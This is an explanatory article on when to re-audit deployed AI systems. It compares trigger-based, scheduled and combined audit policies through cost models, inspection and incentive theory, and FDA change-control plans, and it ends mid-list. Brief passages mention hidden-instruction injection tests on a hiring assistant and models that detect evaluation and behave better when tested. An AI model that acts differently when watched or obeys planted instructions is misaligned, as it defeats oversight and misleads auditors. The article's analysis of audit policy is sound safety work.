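# When to audit an AI system again: after specified changes, on a fixed schedule, or both

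## What can change after an AI system has been audited, and what are the two rules for auditing it again?

In an audit of an AI system, someone independent of the team that built it examines the system against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others rely on. Those others may include a regulator, a customer, an insurer, or the people whose applications and claims the system sorts. An auditor may look for unequal treatment of men and women, weakness against attack, or abilities that a criminal could misuse. The auditor sees the system only as it is on the dates of the audit. The company that runs the system can change it the next day, and so can the suppliers whose models and services the company uses.

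An event-triggered policy requires a new audit of an AI system when a specified event occurs, such as a change of model. A periodic policy requires one at fixed intervals, regardless of what has happened in between. A combined policy requires an audit after specified events and also sets a maximum time between audits.

### Audits, tests and monitoring

The word "audit" came to AI from older fields. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, reprints the definition in ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management. By this definition, auditors follow a documented procedure to gather objective evidence, judge how far it meets the criteria, and are not responsible for what they examine. Staff from another department can meet that last condition, so the definition covers internal audits as well as audits by customers and outside bodies.

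Not all writers on AI accept internal audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an auditing system for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and they consider a company's internal audit department too close to the company to give credible assurance on its own. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of language models that decide whether to invest in start-ups, calls for an auditor other than the system's maker. This dispute affects how far to trust an audit but makes little difference to when to repeat it, since internal and external audits go out of date in the same way.

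*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of how to audit robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A developer's own test produces an observation, such as the share of photographs an image classifier still labels correctly after a stated amount of noise is added. An auditor has to judge whether such observations, together with logs, documents and development records, are enough to support a claim, and has to state the limits of that judgement. The claim identifies the system, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions under which it should behave that way, and the threshold for a pass. Any of these four can change after the audit, so an audit can go out of date even if the system stays the same.

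*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "monitoring" for any measurement, potentially continuous, of a system that is at least partly in working use. Its categories range from whether the system still functions as intended to its large-scale effects on people. Monitoring produces readings and alerts, often inside the company that operates the system, but unlike an audit it doesn't require anyone to reach a formal conclusion. It can still lead to an audit. Participants in the workshops behind the report wanted operators to set a baseline and a "deviation threshold" beyond which a review would follow. Owotogbe and colleagues add that someone should check an automated alert before treating it as evidence that the system has got worse. The vocabulary is not settled.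 Facchini cites earlier work that uses "continuous auditing" for a near-real-time check that an organisation runs on its own system, which counts as monitoring under the definitions given here.

A re-audit is a fresh examination, full or partial, that renews, narrows or withdraws the earlier conclusion. In Owotogbe and colleagues' scheme for a partial re-audit, the assessor first identifies which of the earlier conclusions a change could have affected, and then asks whether the evidence still supports them. A change counts as harmful here if the audit's conclusion is no longer true after it, even if the change makes the product faster, cheaper or more pleasant to use.

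### What can change in a deployed system

In an invented example, an employer that receives several thousand job applications a year builds an AI assistant to screen them. The assistant compares each application with the job description and gives it a score from one to ten with a short reason. A recruiter then chooses whom to interview. The assistant uses a language model that the employer does not own, so the employer's software sends each application to a model provider and receives text in return. Recruiters can mark a score as too high or too low and say why. The assistant stores these comments and uses them when it scores later applications.

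Before the launch, an outside auditor feeds the assistant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This is a correspondence experiment, the same kind of design that Facchini used with the names and universities of start-up founders. The scores agree within a margin fixed beforehand, whatever sex or origin the names suggest. The auditor also hides instructions to award a ten in the text of some applications, and the assistant ignores every version of this trick known at the time. The auditor puts both conclusions in the audit report.

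The most obvious change is to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes after deployment into layers. Their model layer includes further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and money). The employer does none of these things, but the provider may. Whether such a change reaches the employer can depend on the name its software uses to call the model. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point at successive versions. An employer who uses an alias may therefore get a different model without changing its own code.

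Facchini distinguishes product drift from version drift. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model, or the provider retires the model. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it serves it, for instance through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Either kind of change is a silent update if it affects behaviour and the provider does not publicly tie it to a version and a date.

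Around the weights sits what Abraham and Bucknall call the system layer, and most of the hiring assistant's day-to-day character comes from it:

- The system prompt is the standing instruction that accompanies every application, such as "score relevant experience above formal education".
- Filters, or classifiers, are smaller models that inspect what goes in or comes out and may block it.
- Retrieval fetches documents for the model to read, in this case the job description and the employer's hiring policy.
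- Tools let the model act or look things up, for example in a staff database or on the web.
- Routing decides which of several models handles a request, perhaps a small one for short applications and a large one for long ones.
- The computing budget limits how much work the model may do on one answer, and so how long it can reason before it gives a score.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that a model reads, belongs to this layer too. Editing any of these components can change behaviour without changing the weights. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on the two services. Abraham and Bucknall also describe a surface layer, where a provider's chat window and programming interface may differ, or where one model may replace another mid-session. In their reading,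 current governance duties apply mainly to the model, although many of the changes happen elsewhere.

The employer writes the prompt and chooses the documents and tools, while the provider controls the weights, its own filters and how it routes requests within its service. If the employer instead ran a model with public weights on its own machines, it would decide when the model changed. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to list every outside component a system depends on and to state how far restricted access to those components limits the audit's conclusion. This requirement was missing from the list they drew from the literature, and they added it after two practitioners in their survey pointed out the gap.

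Persistent memory can also change a system after an audit, though Abraham and Bucknall do not list it. It is information that a system keeps from past use and draws on later, with no change to its weights, and it works much like retrieval. In the hiring assistant, it consists of the recruiters' comments. If recruiters in one office keep marking down applicants with career gaps, the assistant may be doing the same after some months. This would disadvantage women if more women than men have such gaps, but the paired applications from the original audit would not reveal the problem, because they differed only in the name. The change would happen without a release and would have no specific date.

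The last group of changes happens outside the software. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that incoming data shift, that people adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs, and that new or unintended uses appear after launch, as with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016. For the employer, this could mean that applicants have learned which wording scores well, or that a new branch opens in a country where people write their applications differently. It could also mean that a manager uses the assistant to rank existing staff for promotion. The auditor never examined how well the assistant does this, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn that results mislead when people apply them to uses that nobody examined.

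### When the system has stayed the same

An audit can become outdated even if the system, its users and its purpose stay the same. Owotogbe and colleagues list attack methods discovered or reported since the last assessment as a reason for a new one, alongside retraining and changes in deployment. Suppose a researcher publishes a new way of hiding instructions in a document, and it works on the hiring assistant. The effect on the audit depends on its wording. If the auditor wrote that the assistant withstood the attacks known in January, the statement is still true but much less useful. If the auditor wrote that the assistant resists hidden instructions, the statement is false, and was probably false in January too, though nobody could have known it then.

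Better tests can do the same. Rao and colleagues mention models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, and such models may behave differently in ordinary use. A later test that the model does not recognise might overturn a conclusion based on an earlier, more obvious test.

The audit criteria can also change. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions about the same system because they applied different criteria. A legislature or standards body can therefore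 make an audit obsolete by adopting a new criterion, even if the system stays the same.

Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit result still accurately describes the outputs returned under the audited model name, and treats it as a property of the result rather than of the model. How long that period usually lasts is an open question. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, but this is their judgement of the pace of updates, not a measured rate.

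### How the rules work

An event-triggered policy starts with a list. Someone has to write down which events count as triggers, someone has to notice when one occurs, and the news has to reach an auditor who can act on it. Abraham and Bucknall sketch three sorts of trigger:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Someone modifies a prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or similar part | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |
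| Drift | Responses to a large set of test prompts move beyond a threshold | An update to the documentation |
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | A full re-evaluation |

Only the capability trigger leads to anything like a re-audit, and Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations. The three triggers also differ in how people learn that they have been met. Whoever edits a component knows about the edit at once, whereas drift and capability triggers depend on somebody measuring the running system. Other lists add incidents, so that a serious failure prompts a review even if nobody knows what caused it. The argument for all such rules is that they direct effort to where something has happened. A system that nobody changes takes little effort to keep under audit, and an auditor who does return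 knows which change to look at first.

Periodic rules are common outside AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify companies' management systems, requires at least one audit of each certified company every calendar year. According to European Accreditation (2019), a certifier may be stricter but not more lenient, and must treat a delay into the following January as exceptional and record the reason. New York City's yearly bias audit of hiring tools applies the same idea to AI. An audit on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a change, and the auditor can use attacks and tests that have appeared since the last audit.

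Several recent proposals combine the two rules, using scheduled audits to catch whatever the triggers missed. Brundage and colleagues would check things more often the faster they change. They would assess governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, conduct a review after events such as releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for settings that change constantly. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and would become invalid, pending review, if any of them changed materially. They concede that the field has no consensus on how large a change must be to count.

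Owotogbe and colleagues also call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes. They asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements from their literature review, and about 83% of the ratings in the category that includes reassessment were favourable. Comments in the survey persuaded the researchers not to call for repeating tests after every change. The result shows that practitioners find the combination reasonable, but it doesn't show that the combination works, and 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness.

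The hiring assistant shows how the policies differ. Suppose the auditor reports in January. In March the provider points the alias at a newer model, and in May the employer rewrites the system prompt. Recruiters' comments accumulate over the summer, and in October the new method of hiding instructions becomes public.

Under an event-triggered policy that lists changes to the model and the prompt, the employer calls the auditor back in May, and also in March if it has learned that the provider changed the model. The comments and the new attack don't trigger an audit because they aren't on the list. Under an annual policy, the auditor returns the following January and reviews all four developments at once, ten months after the model changed. Under a combined policy, the auditor returns in May and again by a fixed date. Whoever writes the combined policy must also decide whether the May visit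 restarts the twelve-month clock for the whole system or only for the parts the auditor examined.

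## Which rule finds harmful changes sooner for the same money?

Frequent audits find harmful changes sooner but cost more, so a fair comparison of the rules has to count both the money spent on audits and the harm done before anyone notices a change. A small cost model uses three quantities: the cost of an audit, c; the average number of harmful changes a year, λ (lambda); and the yearly cost of each harmful change until an auditor finds it, h. For the hiring assistant, h would include the losses of applicants whom the assistant wrongly marks down, the employer's legal bills and the cost of hiring weaker candidates.

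The model makes the generous assumptions that harmful changes arrive at random and at a steady rate, that every audit detects every harmful change present, and that the employer immediately repairs any fault found.

### Audits on a fixed schedule

If the auditor comes every T years, the employer pays for 1/T audits a year, which cost c/T. A harmful change is as likely to arrive just after an audit as just before one, so on average it lasts for half the interval and costs hT/2. The total yearly cost is

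c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, and this gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(λh))

At that interval the yearly cost is √(2cλh), half of it for audits and half for undetected harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit of the hiring assistant costs $50,000, a harmful change arrives once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and each harmful change costs $400,000 a year while it lasts. The best interval between audits is then about eight and a half months (0.71 years), and audits and harm together cost about $141,000 a year.

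Small errors in the interval add little to the total cost. Annual audits would cost $150,000 a year in total, only 6% more than the optimum, and an interval twice or half as long as the best one adds 25%. An employer would have to misjudge λ by a factor of four to get the interval wrong by a factor of two. Who bears the harm matters more. If the employer bears a tenth of h and the applicants bear the rest, the cheapest interval for the employer is 2.2 years, three times as long as the best interval for the employer and applicants combined.

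### Adding triggers

Now suppose a rule lists certain changes as triggers, and the auditor examines each of these before its release. Let r be the number of triggered audits a year, and let s, the caught share, be the fraction of harmful changes that set off a trigger. Those changes do no harm, because the audit comes first. The other λ(1 − s) harmful changes a year are released without an audit.

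If audits happen only after triggers, and each covers only the change that set it off, nobody ever finds the harmful changes that the triggers miss. After t years the assistant contains λ(1 − s)t of them on average, and they cost λ(1 − s)ht a year. If triggers catch 80% of harmful changes in the hiring example, the yearly loss grows by $40,000 every year and reaches $400,000 after a decade. An auditor who re-examined the whole system each time would also find older faults, but only when the next trigger occurred, and a system that nobody updates may never set one off.

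In a combined policy, the periodic audit serves as a backstop for these missed changes. The calculation is the same as for a periodic policy, with λ(1 − s) in place of λ. The best interval for the backstop is √(2c/(λ(1 − s)h)), and the combined policy costs

cr + √(2cλ(1 − s)h)

Suppose the employer updates the assistant four times a year. Auditing every update would cost $200,000 a year, and the auditor would still miss any harm that arrived without an update, such as through the recruiters' stored comments. A selective rule might require one triggered audit a year and catch 80% of harmful changes. With backstop audits at the best interval, every 1.58 years, the whole policy costs about $113,000 a year.

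| Policy | Audits a year | Audit cost | Undetected harm | Total | Average time a harmful change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, every 8.5 months | 1.41 | $71,000 | $71,000 | $141,000 | 4.2 months |
| Periodic, yearly | 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 6 months |
| Every update, before release | 4 | $200,000 | None, if all harm comes through updates | $200,000 | None, on the same condition |
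| Selective triggers only | 1 | $50,000 | Grows by $40,000 each year | No stable figure | No limit for the missed fifth |
| Selective triggers with a 19-month backstop | 1.63 | $82,000 | $32,000 | $113,000 | 1.9 months |

The advantage of the combined policy depends on how selective the triggers are. It is cheaper than the periodic policy only while r is below √(2λh/c) × (1 − √(1 − s)), which is about 1.56 triggered audits a year in this example. With two a year and the same caught share, the combined policy would cost $163,000. With exactly one a year, the caught share has to exceed about 58% for the combined policy to be cheaper. Whether real triggers reach such a share depends on which changes alter AI behaviour and whether anyone notices those changes.

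Late notice has a similar effect. If the employer learns of a provider's change only after it goes live, each month between the change and the audit adds about $13,000 a year to the cost of the combined policy. A nine-week delay cancels that policy's advantage over the periodic policy.

Another way to compare the rules is to fix the audit budget and compare the delays. Suppose the employer can afford n audits a year. If all of them are evenly spaced, a harmful change stays in place for 1/(2n) years on average. If r of them follow triggers and the rest form the backstop, the average is (1 − s)/(2(n − r)), where s is the share of harmful changes that the triggers catch. Triggers therefore find harmful changes sooner for the same money when s is greater than r/n, meaning that their share of the harmful changes caught is larger than their share of the audits.

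In the example, triggered audits make up 61% of the total and catch 80% of the harmful changes. The same 1.63 audits a year, evenly spaced, would leave a harmful change in place for 3.7 months on average, compared with 1.9 months under the combined policy. But under the combined policy, a change that the triggers miss can last for 19 months, whereas no change could last longer than 7.4 months on the even schedule. A regulator most worried about one severe fault going unnoticed for a long time might reasonably prefer the even schedule, despite its worse average.

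A backstop is also of little use for a system with a short life. If the employer plans to retire the assistant within about 2.2 years, even one scheduled audit halfway through would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

### When audits miss things

No real audit detects everything. Suppose each audit has a probability d of detecting a given harmful change, independently of earlier audits. The first audit after the change comes after T/2 on average. The auditor then needs 1/d − 1 further audits on average to find it, and each adds a full interval. The mean delay becomes

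T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With d = 0.8, harmful changes last 50% longer than they would with perfect audits. The cheapest response is to audit more often, about every seven months, which brings the periodic policy's cost to $173,000 a year.

Triggers lose value too, because an auditor who examines the right change can still miss the fault. The effective share caught therefore falls from s to sd, here from 80% to 64%. The combined policy now costs about $154,000, and its saving over the periodic policy shrinks from $28,000 to $19,000. The best backstop interval falls from 19 months to between 11 and 12, so a yearly backstop is now about right.

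Independence between audits is a strong assumption. An auditor who repeats the same paired applications every year will miss the penalty for career gaps every time. Repeating a test will also fail to expose a model that recognises the test and behaves well during it. The chance of detecting such faults stays at zero however often the test is repeated, so using a different test helps more.

### What inspection theory adds

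Mathematicians worked out the periodic case long before anyone audited AI. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963), in *Optimum Checking Procedures*, considered equipment whose failure comes to light only when someone checks it. Each check has a price, and so does each unit of time for which a failure goes unnoticed. If failure is equally likely at every moment, evenly spaced checks are best, and the best interval x satisfies

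e^(λx) − λx − 1 = λc/h

With the hiring figures, this gives eight months, close to the eight and a half from the simpler formula. The results differ because Barlow and colleagues minimise the cost up to the first detection, while the simpler formula covers an endless series of changes. If failure becomes more likely as the equipment ages, checks should become more frequent. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (1992) studies the same kind of cost problem when checks happen at random times and their average frequency can rise but never fall.

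Machines usually wear out gradually, whereas the risk in an AI system is more likely to jump on the day someone releases a new version. By the same logic, checks belong around releases, and a rule that triggers a check at each release does this without anyone having to know the release dates in advance.

A result from control engineering favours triggers more strongly. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) studies a quantity that noise pushes up and down and that a controller can reset to zero. In the simplest case, the quantity follows a random walk, and the aim is to keep its average squared distance from zero small. In suitable units, the squared distance grows on average by one per unit of time after a reset, so resetting at fixed intervals of length T gives an average of T/2. If the controller instead resets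 whenever the quantity reaches a distance a from zero, resets are a² apart on average and the average squared distance is a²/6. When both rules reset equally often, so that T = a², the average squared distance is three times as large under the periodic rule.

The factor of three depends on conditions that AI audits don't meet. The controller's sensor measures the relevant quantity continuously, at no cost and without error, and the reset works instantly. The employer has no such sensor for unfair scores from the hiring assistant, so it must order an audit to find out whether they exist. It can cheaply monitor only a stand-in, such as a version number or the average score, and the caught share measures how good that stand-in is.

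### Fixed intervals and thresholds in structural engineering

Structural engineers have compared the two kinds of rule in more detail and calculated their costs. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2020) models a steel component in which a crack grows over 30 years. It compares the best fixed interval with the best threshold rule, which requires an inspection just before the calculated yearly probability of failure reaches a set level. It also computes an adaptive policy, which chooses each inspection and repair using everything learned about the crack so far.

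| Cost of inspection, repair and failure | Best fixed interval | Best threshold | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 100 and 10,000 | 69.17 | 65.62 | 58.35 |
| 1, 50 and 1,000 | 17.06 | 16.69 | 12.45 |

The figures are expected lifetime costs, with later costs discounted. The threshold rule saves 5% in the first case and 2% in the second. When Morato and colleagues recalculated the second case by simulation, the fixed interval was slightly cheaper (16.28, against 16.43 for the threshold), but the margins of error overlapped. In a third case, where failure was cheap relative to inspection, the best version of each rule was never to inspect.

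In the second case, changing the repair rule affected cost more than changing when inspections took place. Under the simple rules, engineers repaired the component as soon as one inspection suggested a crack. Waiting for two such results in a row cut the simulated cost by 13%, to 14.17, with the fixed interval and by 19%, to 13.29, with the threshold. Under the original repair rule, the choice between a fixed interval and a threshold had changed the cost by about 2% at most. For AI audits, this suggests that debating timing can distract from what happens after a finding, such as whether the auditor confirms it before the employer pays for an expensive repair.

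Timing also affected which inspection was worth buying. Morato and colleagues added a more informative inspection at twice the price. It raised the cost from 16.23 to 18.08 on a fixed schedule, because many visits came when there was little to learn, but lowered it from 16.40 to 15.55 under the threshold rule. By analogy, AI auditors might save their most thorough audits for when they have a specific reason to expect a problem, though nobody has tested this on AI systems.

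Only one of these structural studies, Bismut and Straub's *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (2021), computed a true combined policy. It modelled a steel frame of the kind that supports an offshore wind turbine, with 22 places where cracks may form and a service life of 40 years. Engineers inspect the frame at fixed intervals and also whenever the calculated yearly probability of failure passes a threshold. The best plan had a seven-year interval, and nearly all its benefit came from the schedule. With that interval in place, raising the threshold tenfold only changed the lifetime cost from 21.4 to 20.1, which Bismut and Straub regard as similar.

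Revising the plan after the first inspection saved only 5–10%, and the researchers suggest that this was because the inspection had found nothing surprising. Their result may not apply to AI, because a provider can replace a model overnight without warning, whereas a crack grows roughly as the equations predict, so an engineer can set a good schedule years ahead.

In *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) found a larger gap between simple and flexible rules in a system of ten components. The best simple rule was to inspect when the system's calculated failure probability passed a threshold, giving priority to the components most likely to fail. It cost about 42% more than a policy a computer learned by trial and error in simulation. Inspections cost more under the learned policy than under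 the three best simple rules, but better-timed repairs made up the difference.

In *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, Castro and Landesa (2024) use the results of each inspection to schedule the next. Defects appear at random times, as harmful changes do in the cost model. The next inspection comes sooner if the inspector finds more defects or if the largest defect is bigger, but there is always a minimum gap to allow for preparation. They note that periodic inspections are easier to run but can cost more, though they don't calculate the difference for their own system. An AI auditor could do the same, for example by returning four months after a poor result and a year after a good one.

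All these thresholds differ from the triggers in AI proposals. The engineers calculate the probability of failure from a model of cracking and from past inspections, so the threshold rule is closer to a well-informed schedule than to an alarm. The modest savings from thresholds therefore don't show that reliable notice of an actual change would save as little.

### When the audited company responds to the rule

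A company that knows the audit rule can adapt to it, which the analysis so far has ignored. It can tidy up before a scheduled audit, and it can avoid changes that count as triggers, for instance by splitting a large change into small ones. In the hiring example, triggers are no longer worth their cost if such avoidance lowers the share of harmful changes they catch from 80% to below 58%.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask whether inspections should be predictable when the inspected firm can respond. In their model, a firm's product switches at random between high and low quality. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely, but outsiders cannot see that effort. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator pays for each inspection, learns the true quality and publishes it. The regulator wants the firm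 to make full effort throughout, and commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect.

Effort pays off for the firm only if quality is still high when the inspector arrives, so an inspection in the distant future gives it little reason to try. Let W be the time until the next inspection, ρ the rate at which the firm discounts future income, μ the rate at which quality changes, and k the cost of full effort relative to the gain from a perfect reputation. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

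E[e^(−(ρ+μ)W)] ≥ q, where q = k(ρ + μ)/μ

The left side is the expected discounted value of the next inspection. On a fixed schedule, it is lowest just after an inspection, when the firm knows the next one is a long way off. The interval has to be short enough to motivate the firm even then, so the incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. If inspections are equally likely at every moment, the incentive stays constant and never has to be stronger than necessary.

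The invented values ρ = 0.1, μ = 0.9 and k = 0.45, which give q = 0.5, illustrate the saving. To keep the firm working, fixed inspections can be at most 0.69 years apart, or 1.44 a year. Random inspections achieve this with an average of one a year.

Random timing is a drawback, however, when the regulator also wants to know the quality, because some inspections come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn, and others come very late. In the earlier cost model, if audits are equally likely at every moment and come once a year on average, a harmful change lasts for a year on average before an auditor finds it, compared with six months on a fixed yearly schedule. The best random policy for the hiring assistant would cost $200,000 a year, against $141,000 for the best fixed one. The employer would have to behave noticeably better under random audits to make up the difference.

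Varas and colleagues prove that the regulator's best policy depends on whether information or incentives matter more. Predictable reviews are best if only information matters, and random inspections, equally likely at every moment, are best if only incentives matter. When both matter, the best policy may be either a fixed date or a mixture. In the mixture, the regulator waits a set period after each inspection, then inspects the firm with some probability. If it doesn't inspect then, an inspection is equally likely at every moment from then on. The length of the waiting period can depend on the last result. They mention British schools, where inspectors returned to inadequate schools every two years and to outstanding ones every five.

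When information has some value of its own, cheap inspections are a reason to use fixed dates, because the regulator will inspect often anyway and this creates the incentive at no extra cost. Expensive inspections and costly effort are reasons to inspect at random. As real-world evidence for the effect on incentives, Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which injury rates at American firms fell by 9.4% after random safety inspections, relative to firms that had none. The experiment supports inspecting firms, but it didn't compare random visits with scheduled ones.

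The best rule differs in other models, depending on their details. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models a worker on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The employer fires the worker if an inspection reveals shirking. Periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings breakthroughs forward, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Keeping an AI system within the terms of its audit looks more like delaying breakdowns. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspected party can report its own breaches. The best rule in that model is to inspect at predictable intervals, but to stop inspections while the party admits to being out of compliance. This rule needs no randomness and resembles a combined policy, with self-reports alongside a schedule.

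Several assumptions in the model of Varas and colleagues fail for AI, and they affect the choice of rule in different ways:

- Inspections reveal quality fully. AI audits don't, and a firm may put its effort into whatever the auditor is known to test.
- The regulator publishes every result, and reputation is the firm's only reward. If an AI audit stays confidential, this incentive disappears. Fines or contract terms could replace it, and Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial incentives would make predictable inspections more attractive.
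- The firm's own effort determines quality. The employer in the hiring example can't stop the provider from changing the model, so surprise audits of the employer would put pressure on the wrong company.
- The regulator can commit to the rule and carry it out. A surprise audit needs access without notice, which is hard to arrange if the auditor depends on the company for logs, documents and test accounts.
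- The basic model contains no visible events such as releases, so it can't rank triggers against schedules. It bears only on how to time the backstop.

Inspections work less well when a company can alter its AI system quickly. They discipline the firm in the model because quality lasts, so a firm that neglects its product today will probably still have a poor one when the inspector comes. An employer can switch on a strict filter the day before an audit and switch it off the day after. If quality changes at a rate of 12 a year instead of 0.9, and the other figures stay the same, the regulator needs about ten random inspections a year to keep the firm working on quality. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $500,000 a year. Frequent automated checks or tamper-evident logs would be a more plausible defence against this behaviour than full audits.

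Making the audit date partly unpredictable adds little expected harm, though. Suppose the hiring assistant's backstop audit comes on an unannounced date between 15 and 23 months after the last one, instead of at exactly 19 months. The average gap is the same, but a harmful change that the triggers missed lasts about four days longer on average, which adds roughly $500 a year to the expected harm. The employer still knows that no scheduled audit will come in the first 15 months. After that, it would have to keep the assistant in good order for up to eight months to be sure of passing, whereas a fixed date would require only a week of preparation.

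## How does the FDA decide which changes to an AI medical device need a new review?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used an event-triggered policy for medical devices for decades. A company needs the agency's permission to sell most devices above the lowest risk level, and it needs another review if it later makes certain changes. The permission doesn't expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. AI software fits this expectation poorly because makers can improve it by retraining it on new data.

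The FDA decides which changes need a new review through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The agency authorises the plan together with the device.

### The ordinary rule for changes

Devices reach the US market by three main routes. Most moderate-risk devices need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

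Federal regulations require the maker of a cleared device to file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use (21 CFR 807.81). The maker of an approved device must file a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness (21 CFR 814.39).

For smaller changes, the maker only needs to keep a record in its quality system, the procedures it uses to control design and production. For devices with premarket approval, the maker must also list these changes in periodic reports to the FDA, according to the agency's guidance as transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024).

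In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017), the FDA turned the regulation for cleared devices into a series of questions. If a change only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its cleared specification, a record is normally enough. For other changes, the maker asks whether the change:

- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control;
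- requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm;
- could significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use.

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the maker should file a new 510(k). For a bug fix that restores the cleared behaviour, the maker would usually only need to keep a record in its own files. A retrained model that finds more tumours but raises more false alarms would probably need a submission.

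The FDA's trigger is the possible effect of a change on patients, whereas the component triggers sketched by Abraham and Bucknall would require disclosure of any edit to a prompt or filter. The FDA's approach keeps reviews selective, but the maker has to predict the effect, and the maker also pays for a review and waits for the result.

### What a change control plan contains

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) or supplement, even if it would otherwise have required one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, gives detailed advice that is not legally binding. In the December 2024 text, a plan has three parts.

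The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve measured performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the updates, and whether all customers will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves and suggests that makers set firm limits on what such updates can change.

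The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the maker will collect and label new data, make sure that they represent the patients concerned, and keep test data away from the developers.
- Re-training covers which parts of the model may change and what starts the process, such as a set quantity of new data, a measured drift or a date.
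- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- Update procedures cover how the maker will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the planned tests control the risks. The maker also has to consider how one change affects another and the combined effect of making them all.

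The FDA examines the test protocol once, and the maker then applies it to each update, so the agency does not have to review every update itself. The maker's own test is not an audit in the sense used here, because nobody independent has to examine the results before release. The protection depends on whether the maker follows the protocol honestly and whether the protocol tests for the right faults.

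### One change, from plan to release

The FDA illustrates the process with six hypothetical devices. One is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to re-train the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the reduction must be statistically significant, and the share of real episodes that the software detects (its sensitivity) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

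The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The maker then has to show with 95% confidence that the new version detects more than 87%. If the new version detects a share p of n test episodes, the lower confidence limit is approximately

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the new version detects 890 of 1,000 episodes, this limit is 87.4% and the update passes. If it detects 178 of 200, its measured sensitivity is the same 89%, but the limit is 85.4% and the update fails. A small test leaves too much doubt, so the maker needs to collect enough cases. (The formula treats the original 90% as exact. A real analysis would allow for error in that figure too.)

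If the update passes on both false alarms and sensitivity, the maker does not need to ask the FDA again. It revises the labelling, tells users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version.

In a second version of the example, the re-trained model can predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan didn't mention prediction and had no method for testing it.

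The other five examples draw the line in similar places:

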